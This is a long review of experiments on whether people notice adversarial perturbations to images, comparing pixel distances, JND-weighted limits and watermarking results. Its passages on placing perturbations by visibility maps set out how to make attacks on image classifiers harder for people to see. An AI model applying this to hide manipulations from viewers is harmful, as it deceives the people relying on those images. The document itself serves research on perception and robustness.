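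Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, altered 12 ImageNet photographs using only real attacks. They applied FGSM, PGD and four others at five strengths each, which gave 360 pictures. Eighteen people rated these under controlled lighting in a laboratory, with the original always on the left. The scale ran from 5 for "imperceptible", through 4 for "perceptible, but not annoying", down to 1 for "very annoying". Only the step between 5 and 4 measures whether people noticed the change, because the lower ratings grade how annoying they found it.

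They then compared the average ratings with 18 measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure puts the pictures in exactly the same order as people do.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| l2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| l0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| l-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

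Fezza and colleagues conclude that lp distances are unsuitable for judging adversarial images, though they call l2 acceptable. Their results support l2 more strongly than that. By rank correlation, l2 tied with PSNR and beat every other measure except MAD, including a dozen that image-quality researchers had designed to improve on it. The tie was inevitable because all the pictures were the same size. L2 and PSNR differed in linear correlation because they use different scales. Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings before calculating that correlation, and PSNR's logarithmic scale evidently suited the curve better.

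l2 probably does so well here, after failing so clearly on the macaw, mainly because the attacks vary so much in strength. Fezza and colleagues deliberately covered everything from invisible to very annoying distortions, and their strongest FGSM setting was 200 times the weakest. Under Chou and Li's rule, l2 and a threshold-weighted distance can rank two pictures differently only if their l2 distances are within a factor of 9.8. Many of the pairs were much further apart than that, so almost any measure that rises with the strength of an attack would have ranked them correctly. All six attacks also follow the same network's gradients, and none of them resembles a uniform loss of contrast. The correlation of 0.958 is good evidence that l2 separates mild attacks from severe ones, but much weaker evidence about how well it ranks attacks of similar size near the threshold.

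Other ratings of a single type of attack at different strengths show similar results. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with their originals on a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets of up to 8 and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32.

### Different attacks at similar distances

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, come closer to testing near the threshold. They altered photographs of faces using 24 combinations of four attacks and various budgets. Online workers first saw an unaltered face and a heavily attacked one. They then saw faces one at a time and said whether each was altered or unaltered, or that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority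 answer counted. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Across all 24 combinations, the rank correlation between the average l2 distance and people's accuracy is about 0.77. Among the 18 combinations with an average l2 distance below 8, it drops to about 0.53, as one would expect when the distances are more alike.

The clearest reversal is between two attacks, NES and Square. People were right 82% of the time about NES at an average l2 distance of 9.1, but only 60% of the time about Square at 10.0. The 60% may be a fluke, because accuracy for Square went from 71% to 60% to 95% as the budget rose. In a smaller reversal, people were right 54% of the time about an attack called Bandits at a distance of 6.7, compared with 68% for NES at 6.6. Each accuracy seems to be based on 100 faces, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap between Bandits and NES is only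 about twice its own standard error.

Even a perfect measure of visibility would trace a curve when plotted against accuracy, because accuracy starts near 50% and can't exceed 100%. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues are therefore wrong to fault l2 for not being related to accuracy by a straight line. A better test is whether all four attacks fall on the same curve, and their data suggest that they do so only roughly. The researchers also found that attacks were easier to see on brightly lit faces with large areas of skin, as a JND map would predict.

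More recent studies find larger differences between attacks, although they control l-infinity rather than l2. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. They told the participants that half of the pictures were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84% of the pictures altered by AnyAttack, 54% of those altered by SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those altered by each of two versions of M-Attack. The results show that attacks with the same l-infinity budget can look very different, but the percentages aren't detection rates, since everyone had to pick half of the pictures.

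*IAP* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast for an attack that alters only a small patch of the picture and takes visibility into account both in placing the patch and in changing its pixels. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of clean and altered pictures and could also answer that both looked clean. They identified the altered picture 4.2% of the time for this attack and 94.5% of the time for an ordinary patch attack. The gap shows how much an attacker can gain by aiming for invisibility directly, but it isn't a test of l2 alone because it reflects both the size and the position of the changes.

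People also agree with each other more than they agree with a pixel distance. Salamati and colleagues showed 20 people up to 20 altered versions of a picture and asked them to pick the five that looked closest to the original. On average, participants' choices differed from one another's by less than one picture, and from the ranking by l1 distance by more than one.

### One budget, several detection rates

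At the same perturbation budget, detection rates vary widely between experiments. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants mostly missed the changes at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, but a majority noticed them at 4/255 and over 80% did at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes at 8/255, a standard budget in this research, may be too noticeable for an attack to count as successful.

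Redgrave and Czajka's result at 4/255 is close to Sen and colleagues' threshold of 4 levels for FGSM on the panda, but their result at 8/255 is far above the 60.8% in the face study and the 27.4% in Zhao and colleagues' other test. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw examples of clean and altered pictures beforehand, including a faint alteration. They also saw every photograph in five versions, one clean and four altered, so they could compare a picture with other versions they remembered. Zhao and colleagues' participants had neither advantage, and the attack was one of the less visible ones.

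Viewing time also affects whether people notice a perturbation. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a test in which 50 people saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and said whether they were identical. For small perturbations designed to disturb neurons in the visual system, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Showing pictures this briefly is a far weaker test of whether a perturbation is visible than letting people switch between the two pictures for as long as they like.

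For this reason, a low detection rate or a result near chance doesn't establish that an attack is imperceptible in general. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish this either, because it may only mean that the study was too small. *SCOOTER* addresses this second problem by requiring positive evidence of similarity. Its raters score pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and an attack passes only if the average scores for altered and real pictures demonstrably differ by no more than 0.2. Even the most convincing of the six unrestricted attacks failed, averaging −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real pictures in the same test. The attack that fooled the target model most often, 92% of the time, was also the most obvious to people.

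The 346 people in that study never knowingly compared a picture with its original, and automatic measures agreed poorly with their ratings. Of 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, the best one seldom reached a rank correlation of 0.3 with the ratings within a single attack, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Fezza and colleagues found much higher correlations, but their raters had the original beside them and saw pictures that differed greatly in the strength of the attack.

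## Noticing a change and seeing a different object

People notice a white scratch drawn across a photograph of a cat, but they still see a cat. A smaller edit can turn one handwritten digit into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the l2 distance between the two images is at most √20, or about 4.5. A white line down the blank margin of the same 3 changes 28 pixels and gives a larger distance, about 5.3, but people still see a 3.

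Defenders need the budget to rule out changes like the one to the 3, because adversarial training would otherwise teach the model wrong answers.

A change to an image must be visible to alter which object people say they see, but many visible changes don't affect their answer. Experiments on recognition and experiments on detection can therefore give very different limits.

### Classifying thumbnails

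Sharif and colleagues tested image recognition in 399 people recruited online. They used CIFAR-10 photographs and 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Each participant saw 25 pictures, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

One group saw the originals, another saw copies altered to fool a neural network but not people, and a third saw copies altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. For the digits, a member of the team made the misleading copies by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, a program searched for copies that fooled the network, favouring high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original for one group and low SSIM for the other.

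| Distance and amount of change | Originals labelled correctly | Copies meant to fool only the network | Copies meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, just under 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 on the 0-to-1 scale (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People's average confidence was still 4.19 for the hand-edited digits, so they evidently saw a different digit. For the misleading photographs in the l2 test, average confidence was 2.97, compared with 4.31 for the originals. Many of the misleading photographs had probably become hard to recognize without coming to look like a different object.

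The l2 result also depends on a very large distance limit. The limit of 6 is twelve times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and amounts to a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels per value. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted limit in earlier work, so they tried 6 and judged it reasonable because people still labelled 89% of the milder copies correctly. They concede that a lower limit might make it impossible to mislead people, though it might also stop attacks from fooling the network.

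Sharif and colleagues distinguish two ways a distance can fail. First, similar pictures can be far apart. Other researchers slightly rotated and shifted thumbnails of a dog and a horse, and both animals are still easy to recognise, but the l2 distances from the originals are at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4. Second, dissimilar pictures can be close together, as the 57% in the table shows. A larger budget doesn't help here, just as it didn't for visibility, because a budget large enough to include the rotated dog would also include many pictures that people misread.

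Sen and colleagues object that this design depends on people miscategorising low-resolution thumbnails, whereas people can notice a small change in a normal-sized picture well before they would call it something else. Their own experiment therefore measured when people notice a change. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 89% as evidence that a change of 6 is invisible. It is a weaker objection to the 57%, because people can't miscategorise a copy more often than its original unless the two look different.

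### When the model is right to change its mind

Tramèr and colleagues study what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of ordinary adversarial images. Such an image is altered within the perturbation budget so that people give it a new label but the model's label stays the same.

To make one from a handwritten 8, their program searches the training pictures of other digits, rotating and shifting them slightly, and picks the closest match, say a 3. It then finds the pixels that differ between the two, groups them into clusters, and copies only some of the clusters into the 8. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw a picture agreed on a new digit.

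By this standard, 55 of 100 attacks with an l0 limit succeeded, and the successful ones changed 26 pixels on average. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, 21% succeeded, and with a budget of 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand at the 0.4 budget, the success rate was 88%. A budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 levels, which is clearly visible, yet researchers had assumed that changes within this budget would not alter the correct label.

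One defence came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change within that budget. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the changed images only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but its standard for a correct label is the original picture's label.

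Training networks to resist attacks made this problem worse. On the automated examples at 0.4 that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Five networks built to resist attacks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time, although the changes exceeded the budgets that some of them were built for. This is a serious problem for the minimum-requirement argument, because the correct label can change within the 0.4 budget, at a distance that varies from picture to picture.

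Tramèr and colleagues also give two examples with photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22, then added random noise of the same l2 size to the originals. They call the noise imperceptible, which is doubtful. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 19 is a root-mean-square change of about 12 levels, slightly more than the evenly spread noise that Wu and colleagues found easy to see. But the comparison holds even if the noise is visible, because the noisy photograph still shows a goldfinch, while the edited one shows a pineapple.

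### Why a better formula won't settle it

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of the same kind than to any picture of another kind. Such a distance would put the goldfinch closer to every other goldfinch than to the pineapple, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Suppose someone had an aligned distance and one correctly labelled picture of each kind of object. They could classify any new picture by copying the label of the picture nearest to it under that distance. Alignment guarantees that the nearest picture shows the same kind of object, so the label would always be right. Anyone who could write down an aligned distance would therefore have already solved object recognition.

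The proof applies to any distance, including SSIM. In one example, Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors, Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. By SSIM, the photograph with the wrong face is more similar to the original (0.95) than a noisy copy of the original is (0.87).

The theorem rules out a distance that is right for every picture, but not one that is right for most pictures or within a narrow range. At an l2 distance of 0.012, for example, the change is invisible, so the label people give stays the same. In practice, how far the distance can grow before people's answers change depends heavily on who or what designs the perturbation.

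### Photographs that people misread

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered 224-by-224-pixel photographs of animals. They designed the perturbations with an ordinary network and with adversarially trained networks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the 119 participants then chose among nine categories, including dog, frog and crab.

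At an l2 budget of 30, perturbations from a network trained to resist l2 changes of 3.0 stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that random noise up to an l2 distance of 30 doesn't change people's answers. People can therefore recognise the animal in one image and not in another at the same l2 distance, depending only on the pattern of the perturbation.

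When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. This is strong evidence that many participants saw features of the intended animal and not just a damaged picture. But forcing people to choose can exaggerate this effect. When the images were made from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the pictures for some targets were often unconvincing. Haste is a less likely explanation, because changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category.

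A distance of 30 is large compared with the changes people can notice, although Gaziv and colleagues describe it as small because two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. It amounts to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels, five to ten times the strength at which people in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed real attacks. It is also ten times the largest usual budget for ImageNet. Even attacks made with the most efficient network needed a budget of about 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues' study is strong evidence that l2 distance doesn't track what people see in a picture, but it doesn't show that the usual budget of 3.0 lets an attacker make people see one animal as another.

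Changes within a standard attack budget can make people see a different object in a thumbnail. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best-defended CIFAR-10 model with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The l2 distance of such a change can't exceed 1.74, less than a third of the distance that Sharif and colleagues used. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Three team members labelled the misclassified pictures and were right about 64% of the time on average.

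Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. They kept a picture as valid if one person confidently gave the original label, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave it. In 39% of the 727, or about 280 pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model. Most of the others showed no clear object. Assuming that people would label all the remaining pictures correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%, so a model that labels pictures as people do could not score 100%.

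Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 thumbnails are hard to read even without an attack. Still, the result fits with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations designed against well-defended networks are the ones that affect people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) similarly reports that most of a lecture audience took an attacked house for a road and an attacked sea for a mountain, with both perturbations within 8/255. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from two pictures and the audience had only a few labels to choose from.

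Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies much larger changes that are designed to keep the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, a network still labelled pictures correctly, with almost complete confidence, at an l2 distance of about 16. A second network that was not used to design the changes recognised 49% of the changed pictures, but only about 15% when Borji replaced each change with random noise of the same l2 size. Random noise did more damage than the designed changes, the opposite of what Gaziv and colleagues found with people. The comparison uses a network in place of human viewers because Borji's pilot had only five people, too few to compare the two kinds of change.

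*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests how well networks can stand in for people, using 1,008 generated pictures, each designed to make two well-defended classifiers disagree. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Four classifiers were used to design the pictures, and each matched people's choices about half the time on its own pictures. The average had to be close to 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers. The informative test used 17 well-defended models that had no role in making the pictures. Their labels matched people's choices 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A well-defended network can therefore be used to find changes that alter what people see, even though its labels don't reliably predict what they see.

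### Changes that only tilt the answer

Perturbations can also influence people without changing the apparent object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterned noise, and had them choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They chose an l-infinity budget of 32/255 so that people could notice the perturbation but, given unlimited time, would still name the same animal. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size but no longer matched the picture.

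In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the true perturbations than with the upside-down ones. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% for the true perturbations and 8.9% for the upside-down ones. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from perturbations covering useful parts of the animal.

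Their later experiments avoid this problem by asking questions with no right answer. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. The photograph might show an omelette, with one copy perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some trials, participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who picked the more distorted copy would choose the same one both times, so a preference that changes with the question must come from the content of the perturbations.

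Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Their choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and the bias grew with the budget. At 2/255, people in the cat-or-truck type of experiment followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to design the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time.

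The 2-point bias is statistically reliable but tiny, and people still saw the same object. Even at 16/255, they made few mistakes when naming what a single picture showed. The most informative comparison for l2 distance is between a perturbation and its mirror image, which Veerabadran and colleagues used as a control in one experiment. Mirroring doesn't change a perturbation's l2 size, but people more often chose the image with the unmirrored perturbation as more cat-like. In a separate check, people also judged that image more distorted, so perturbations of the same l2 size differed in both how visible they were and how much they influenced people's choices.

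Borji objected that the 2018 experiment's effects were small, that fooling people is less surprising when they can see the change, and that blur or other distortions might explain the results. The later experiments answer much of the last two objections but not the first. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, are more sceptical about agreement between people and networks in general. They found that it was weak and highly variable, and near chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. If such guesses also explain the preference for the "cat" omelette, people didn't see a cat in it. But they still responded differently to perturbations of the same size, which counts against l2.

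### What a visibility threshold leaves out

A threshold model such as Liu and colleagues' preserves the label only indirectly, by keeping changes too faint to see. Once a change is visible, the model cannot distinguish a scratch from a change that turns the image into a different digit.

Adding a few white pixels in one gap would turn the handwritten 3 into a 5. Chou and Li's luminance formula gives that gap the same threshold as the blank margin, 20 levels, because both are black. Close to the existing strokes, contrast masking raises the threshold further. The model can therefore rate the pixels that change the digit as less visible than a harmless line down the margin. The line is also further from the original in l2 distance.

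Liu and colleagues split each picture into structural and textural images. This gives sharp outlines some protection, and outlines often matter for recognising objects. Veerabadran and colleagues found a weak tendency for people to choose perturbations containing more edges. But Liu and colleagues' split depends on steps in brightness, so the outline of a cat and the outline of its shadow can get the same threshold. Treating them differently would require the model to identify which outline belongs to the cat.

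## Distances weighted by visibility thresholds

Several groups have used JND maps, or simpler weightings, to replace the single limit that attackers usually place on a perturbation. Only some of them asked viewers whether the resulting perturbations were harder to see.

### A separate limit for each pixel

The usual l-infinity budget lets every pixel value change by the same amount. To allow for visibility, one can divide each change δᵢ by the estimated threshold tᵢ and limit the largest ratio:

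max |δᵢ| / tᵢ ≤ α

With α = 1, each pixel's change stays within its own visibility threshold, and with α = 2 it can reach twice that threshold. This per-pixel limit is the l-infinity counterpart of the threshold-weighted distance, which squares and adds the ratios of change to threshold.

In the picture that is half sky and half gravel, the sky has a threshold of 3 levels and the gravel has a threshold of 30. A uniform limit of 8 levels lets the sky change by almost three times its threshold, but the gravel by only about a quarter of its own. With α = 1, the limits equal the thresholds. If every pixel then moves by its full limit, the root-mean-square change is 21.3 levels and the PSNR is 21.6 decibels, compared with 30.1 for a uniform change of 8. The perturbation with threshold-based limits is therefore further from the original in l2 distance but less visible according to the map.

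AdvJND, an attack from 2020, scales the l-infinity limit in this way, using thresholds from Yang's model. It improves picture quality, but researchers who later built on the idea considered its success rate too low for disguising faces in shared photographs. *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes the Perceptual Sensitive Attack, which brings any excessive change back within the limits set by the map. An adjustable coefficient controls the trade-off between visibility and the chance that the altered picture will also fool other models. The attack lowers LPIPS, the distance computed from a network's internal features, by 8% on average compared with leading attacks of the same kind.

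These maps matter most when attackers can't see inside the target model. Attackers with full access often need only very small changes, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda image. Those without it design the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target, which usually takes larger changes. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) studied this case, starting from attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 14 levels.

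### Which thresholds the attacks use

Wang and colleagues also use Yang's model, including its edge detector. Their printed luminance formula omits the "+3" from the dark branch, as several other reprints do. If their program matches the printed formula, the attack barely changed flat areas slightly darker than mid-grey, and this accidental omission may partly explain why its pictures looked better.

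Liu et al. built their 2010 model to improve on Yang's, but no adversarial attack or defence appears to use it. Speed is probably not the reason, since the model is fast and an attacker would need to run it only once per picture. Switching models might not help, either. Liu's model would probably move more of the perturbation into texture, where it is harder to see, but also more into fences and lettering, where it is no harder to see.

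The closest link to the 2010 model is *Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation* (Sun, Jin and Lin, 2022), because Weisi Lin co-wrote both. The paper cites the model as background, but its own method has no JND map. The method searches for an image that fools the network while keeping structural similarity (SSIM) high and keeping both the sum of the absolute pixel changes and the change in brightness gradients low.

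### Weighting by local variance or colour

Luo, Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler weighting in 2018. They divide each pixel's change by the standard deviation of the brightness around it, then add up the results:

D = Σ |δᵢ| / sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation in a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels. A change counts for less where the surroundings vary more, so the distance accounts for contrast masking but not for luminance adaptation.

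Weighting by local standard deviation also treats edges and texture almost alike. On a clean edge between levels 97 and 157, a window with three pixels on one side and six on the other has a standard deviation of 28.3. In gravel, a window with four pixels at one of those levels and five at the other has a standard deviation of 29.8. The two patches therefore get nearly the same weight, although people would notice a stray pixel much sooner on the edge. Liu et al. tried to solve this problem by splitting the picture into layers.

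An l2 distance counts a change of 30 levels in blue as much as the same change in green, although people are less sensitive to blue. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) therefore limited perturbations by how different the colours look instead of by their red, green and blue values. This allows larger pixel changes where the colour difference is hard to see, but it doesn't account for masking by texture.

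Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, combine these ideas. They use Chou and Li's luminance thresholds, with the "+3" in place, to convert each change into a number of just noticeable steps. They then divide by the local standard deviation and weight the three colours by 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, so a change in blue counts about a fifth as much as one in green. (They take the brightest pixel in each 3-by-3 window as the background, where Chou and Li take an average.)

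The combined measure can rank two distortions in the opposite order from l2. In a thumbnail of an aeroplane, the attack changed one pixel by an l2 distance of 210 levels, and the measure was 0.34. In a thumbnail of a dog, it changed one pixel by only 93 levels, but the measure was 1.01.

### What viewers thought

Wang and colleagues ran the most useful viewing test. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three standard attacks, designing the changes on the classifier Inception v3 and testing them on six other networks. They then replaced the uniform limit with thresholds from a JND map and adjusted α until the attacks succeeded about as often as before. A second version set thresholds for wave patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

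Ten volunteers rated 50 pictures from each attack. They saw each altered picture next to its original for two seconds and scored the distortion from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible), with 3 meaning acceptable and 4 meaning slight.

| Attack | Success: uniform limit | Success: pixel map | Success: wave patterns | Rating: uniform limit | Rating: pixel map | Rating: wave patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
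| FGSM | 27.8% | 27.8% | 29.8% | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| MIM | 38.6% | 38.8% | 39.5% | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| DIM | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

The pixel map raised ratings by about one point with almost no loss in average success. This is good evidence that the weighted attacks looked less bad. But every average rating is below 4, so the typical picture still had distortion that people could see.

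Wang and colleagues matched the attacks on success, not on l2 distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the placement of the noise. The weighted perturbations may also have been smaller overall. The better rating for wave patterns doesn't necessarily come from a better threshold model, because the wave version also scales each change by the strength of the network's gradient, while the pixel version moves every value by its full step.

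Although the averages are equal, wave patterns also made attacks weaker against some models. With DIM, switching to wave patterns reduced the success rate against Inception v4, an ordinary network, from 73.6% to 60.5%, but raised it against three adversarially trained networks from about 32% to between 43% and 49%.

In the GreedyFool study, 60 people compared CIFAR-10 thumbnails with altered copies and scored the difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete) within five seconds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues made 150 altered pictures with each of three attacks: their own, one using Luo's variance weighting, and one that changes a single pixel without any visual weighting. Their own attack had the lowest average score for all ten kinds of object, and the single-pixel attack had the highest for most kinds.

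This supports combining several visual effects, but the three attacks also search for pixels in different ways, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would change only the distance measure.

Sun and colleagues also ran a viewing test on eight photographs. Viewers saw two altered copies side by side and scored their preference from −3 to 3, with a positive average favouring the new method. Against four standard attacks, the new method averaged 1.64 to 2.09 when the attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, but only 0.24 to 0.40 when any wrong label would do.

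The new method's PSNR lead was larger in the second case (13.7 to 17.6 decibels) than in the first (10.9 to 15.8 decibels), but viewers showed less preference for it in the second. Their scores also varied much more in that case, with standard deviations between about 1.5 and 1.9. This may be because the team didn't fully correct for which picture was on the left before averaging, which would mix positive and negative scores, but this is a guess.

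Even the clearer result doesn't show that the visual terms helped. When Sun and colleagues removed all three terms, their method still reached a PSNR of 47.56 decibels in the any-label test, compared with 34.85 for the best standard attack. Adding the terms raised it only to 48.55. Nearly all the improvement came from the rest of the procedure, and viewers never compared images made with and without the terms.

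### One vision model judging another

Many other studies rely on computed scores, which can favour a weighting because they make the same assumptions about vision. SSIM is a good example. Suppose a patch of a picture has standard deviation s, and someone adds random noise with standard deviation n that doesn't change the average brightness. The SSIM between the original and noisy patches is then approximately:

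SSIM = (2s² + c) / (2s² + n² + c)

The constant c is usually 58.5 for 8-bit images. With noise of 10 levels, a flat patch has an SSIM of 0.37, while a patch with a standard deviation of 40 has an SSIM of 0.97. Moving noise from flat areas to varied areas therefore raises SSIM, whether or not the noise becomes less visible to people.

Like variance weighting, SSIM underestimates how visible noise is at edges. A patch split evenly between levels 97 and 157 has a standard deviation of 30, and the same noise gives it a score of 0.95. An attack that visibly distorts a clean outline would therefore score nearly as well as one whose noise is hidden by the texture of gravel. Because SSIM and variance weighting share this weakness, an improvement in SSIM won't reveal it.

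The circularity is plainest when an attack optimises the same score that is later used to judge it. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) blend perturbations from several standard attacks, choosing the blend partly by its SSIM. They then use SSIM, LPIPS and a third computed measure to judge how imperceptible the results are to people. Against one defended CIFAR-100 model, DASH succeeded 99.77% of the time with an SSIM of 0.944, compared with 79.14% and 0.832 for a competing attack. The higher success rate is a real result, but the higher SSIM shows that the optimisation worked and isn't independent evidence about human vision. LPIPS is a somewhat better check because the attack didn't optimise it.

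Watermarking researchers face a similar problem, since they need to add a signal that a program can read and people can't see. *CASIAL* provides an unusually clean comparison for l2 distance. *CASIAL* (2026) tests a watermark with and without a JND map, at almost exactly the same PSNR:

| | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Average recovery of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 40.79 | 0.9673 | 0.0202 | 99.82% |
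| With the map | 40.82 | 0.9779 | 0.0074 | 99.40% |

The map cuts LPIPS by 63% while changing the l2 distance by less than half a percent. Without the map, the watermarking network puts strong changes into smooth backgrounds. With it, the message is read slightly less accurately. Two perturbations of nearly the same l2 size can therefore have very different LPIPS scores, but this comparison doesn't show how many people would notice either one.

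Images can also score well on PSNR and SSIM despite visible artefacts. In *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), this often happened when a system was trained only to keep the mean squared error low. Its developers tried three remedies, one of which used a JND map, while keeping PSNR and SSIM about the same. Those two scores alone would not have shown that a remedy was needed.

### Whether staying under the map hides a change

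No published experiment seems to have kept adversarial perturbations strictly within the thresholds of a JND map and asked people whether they could detect them. The attacks by Wang and colleagues used values of α between 2.2 and 2.35, so according to the map, many of their changes should have been visible. They justify this by saying that occasionally exceeding the thresholds caused no severe damage in informal tests. Neither the low ratings nor the improvement over uniform noise therefore shows whether the map's thresholds are accurate.

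*Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) describes another attack that deliberately exceeds the estimated thresholds. It uses one perturbation for many pictures, so it can't adapt to the texture in each. Instead, it sets separate limits for finer and coarser wave patterns, usually for a viewer 60 centimetres from the screen, and relaxes the limits for the finest ones. Its designers report that this made the attack more effective without making it much easier to see.

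Watermarking methods use similar allowances. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a map, based on Chou and Li's work, that estimates contrast masking from how steeply brightness changes and allows more change in blue than in red or green. The system in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* multiplies its hidden signal by a related map and lets the signal reach twice the visibility threshold.

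The developers of that system report that the watermark "can still be visible in some areas", even at a fairly high PSNR. Repetitive patterns appear in large bright or textured areas, such as animal fur. They suggest the map may fail there because it depends only on the original picture and not on the watermark signal. A regular pattern can stand out in fur that would hide random noise of the same strength.

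Adding the map and retraining raised the system's PSNR from about 25 to 38 decibels, which reduced the l2 distance to less than a quarter. Pictures from before and after this step therefore differ because the signal is weaker as well as better placed. The map also made the message slightly harder to read at first, but retraining the decoder fixed this. Attackers usually can't retrain the model they want to fool, so a weighted attack might not regain its strength as the watermark did.

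Setting a separate limit for each pixel also ignores that changes invisible on their own can become visible together. The largest ratio of change to threshold is 1 whether one value changes by its threshold or all 150,528 values do. The threshold-weighted l2 distance is 1 in the first case and 388 in the second, but it can be the same for a regular pattern and random grain.

Thresholds for brightness also don't predict when people will notice a change in hue. Wang and colleagues calculate thresholds from a grey version of the picture and apply them equally to red, green and blue. A perturbation could raise one colour and lower another, shifting the hue while barely changing the brightness.

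### Just noticeable differences for machines

Some researchers use "just noticeable difference" (JND) for the change at which a model reacts. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) add noise to a picture in small steps until the model gives a wrong label. They define the machine's JND as the difference between the resulting picture and the original. The label changed at step 63 for a picture of a dog and at step 70 for a parrot.

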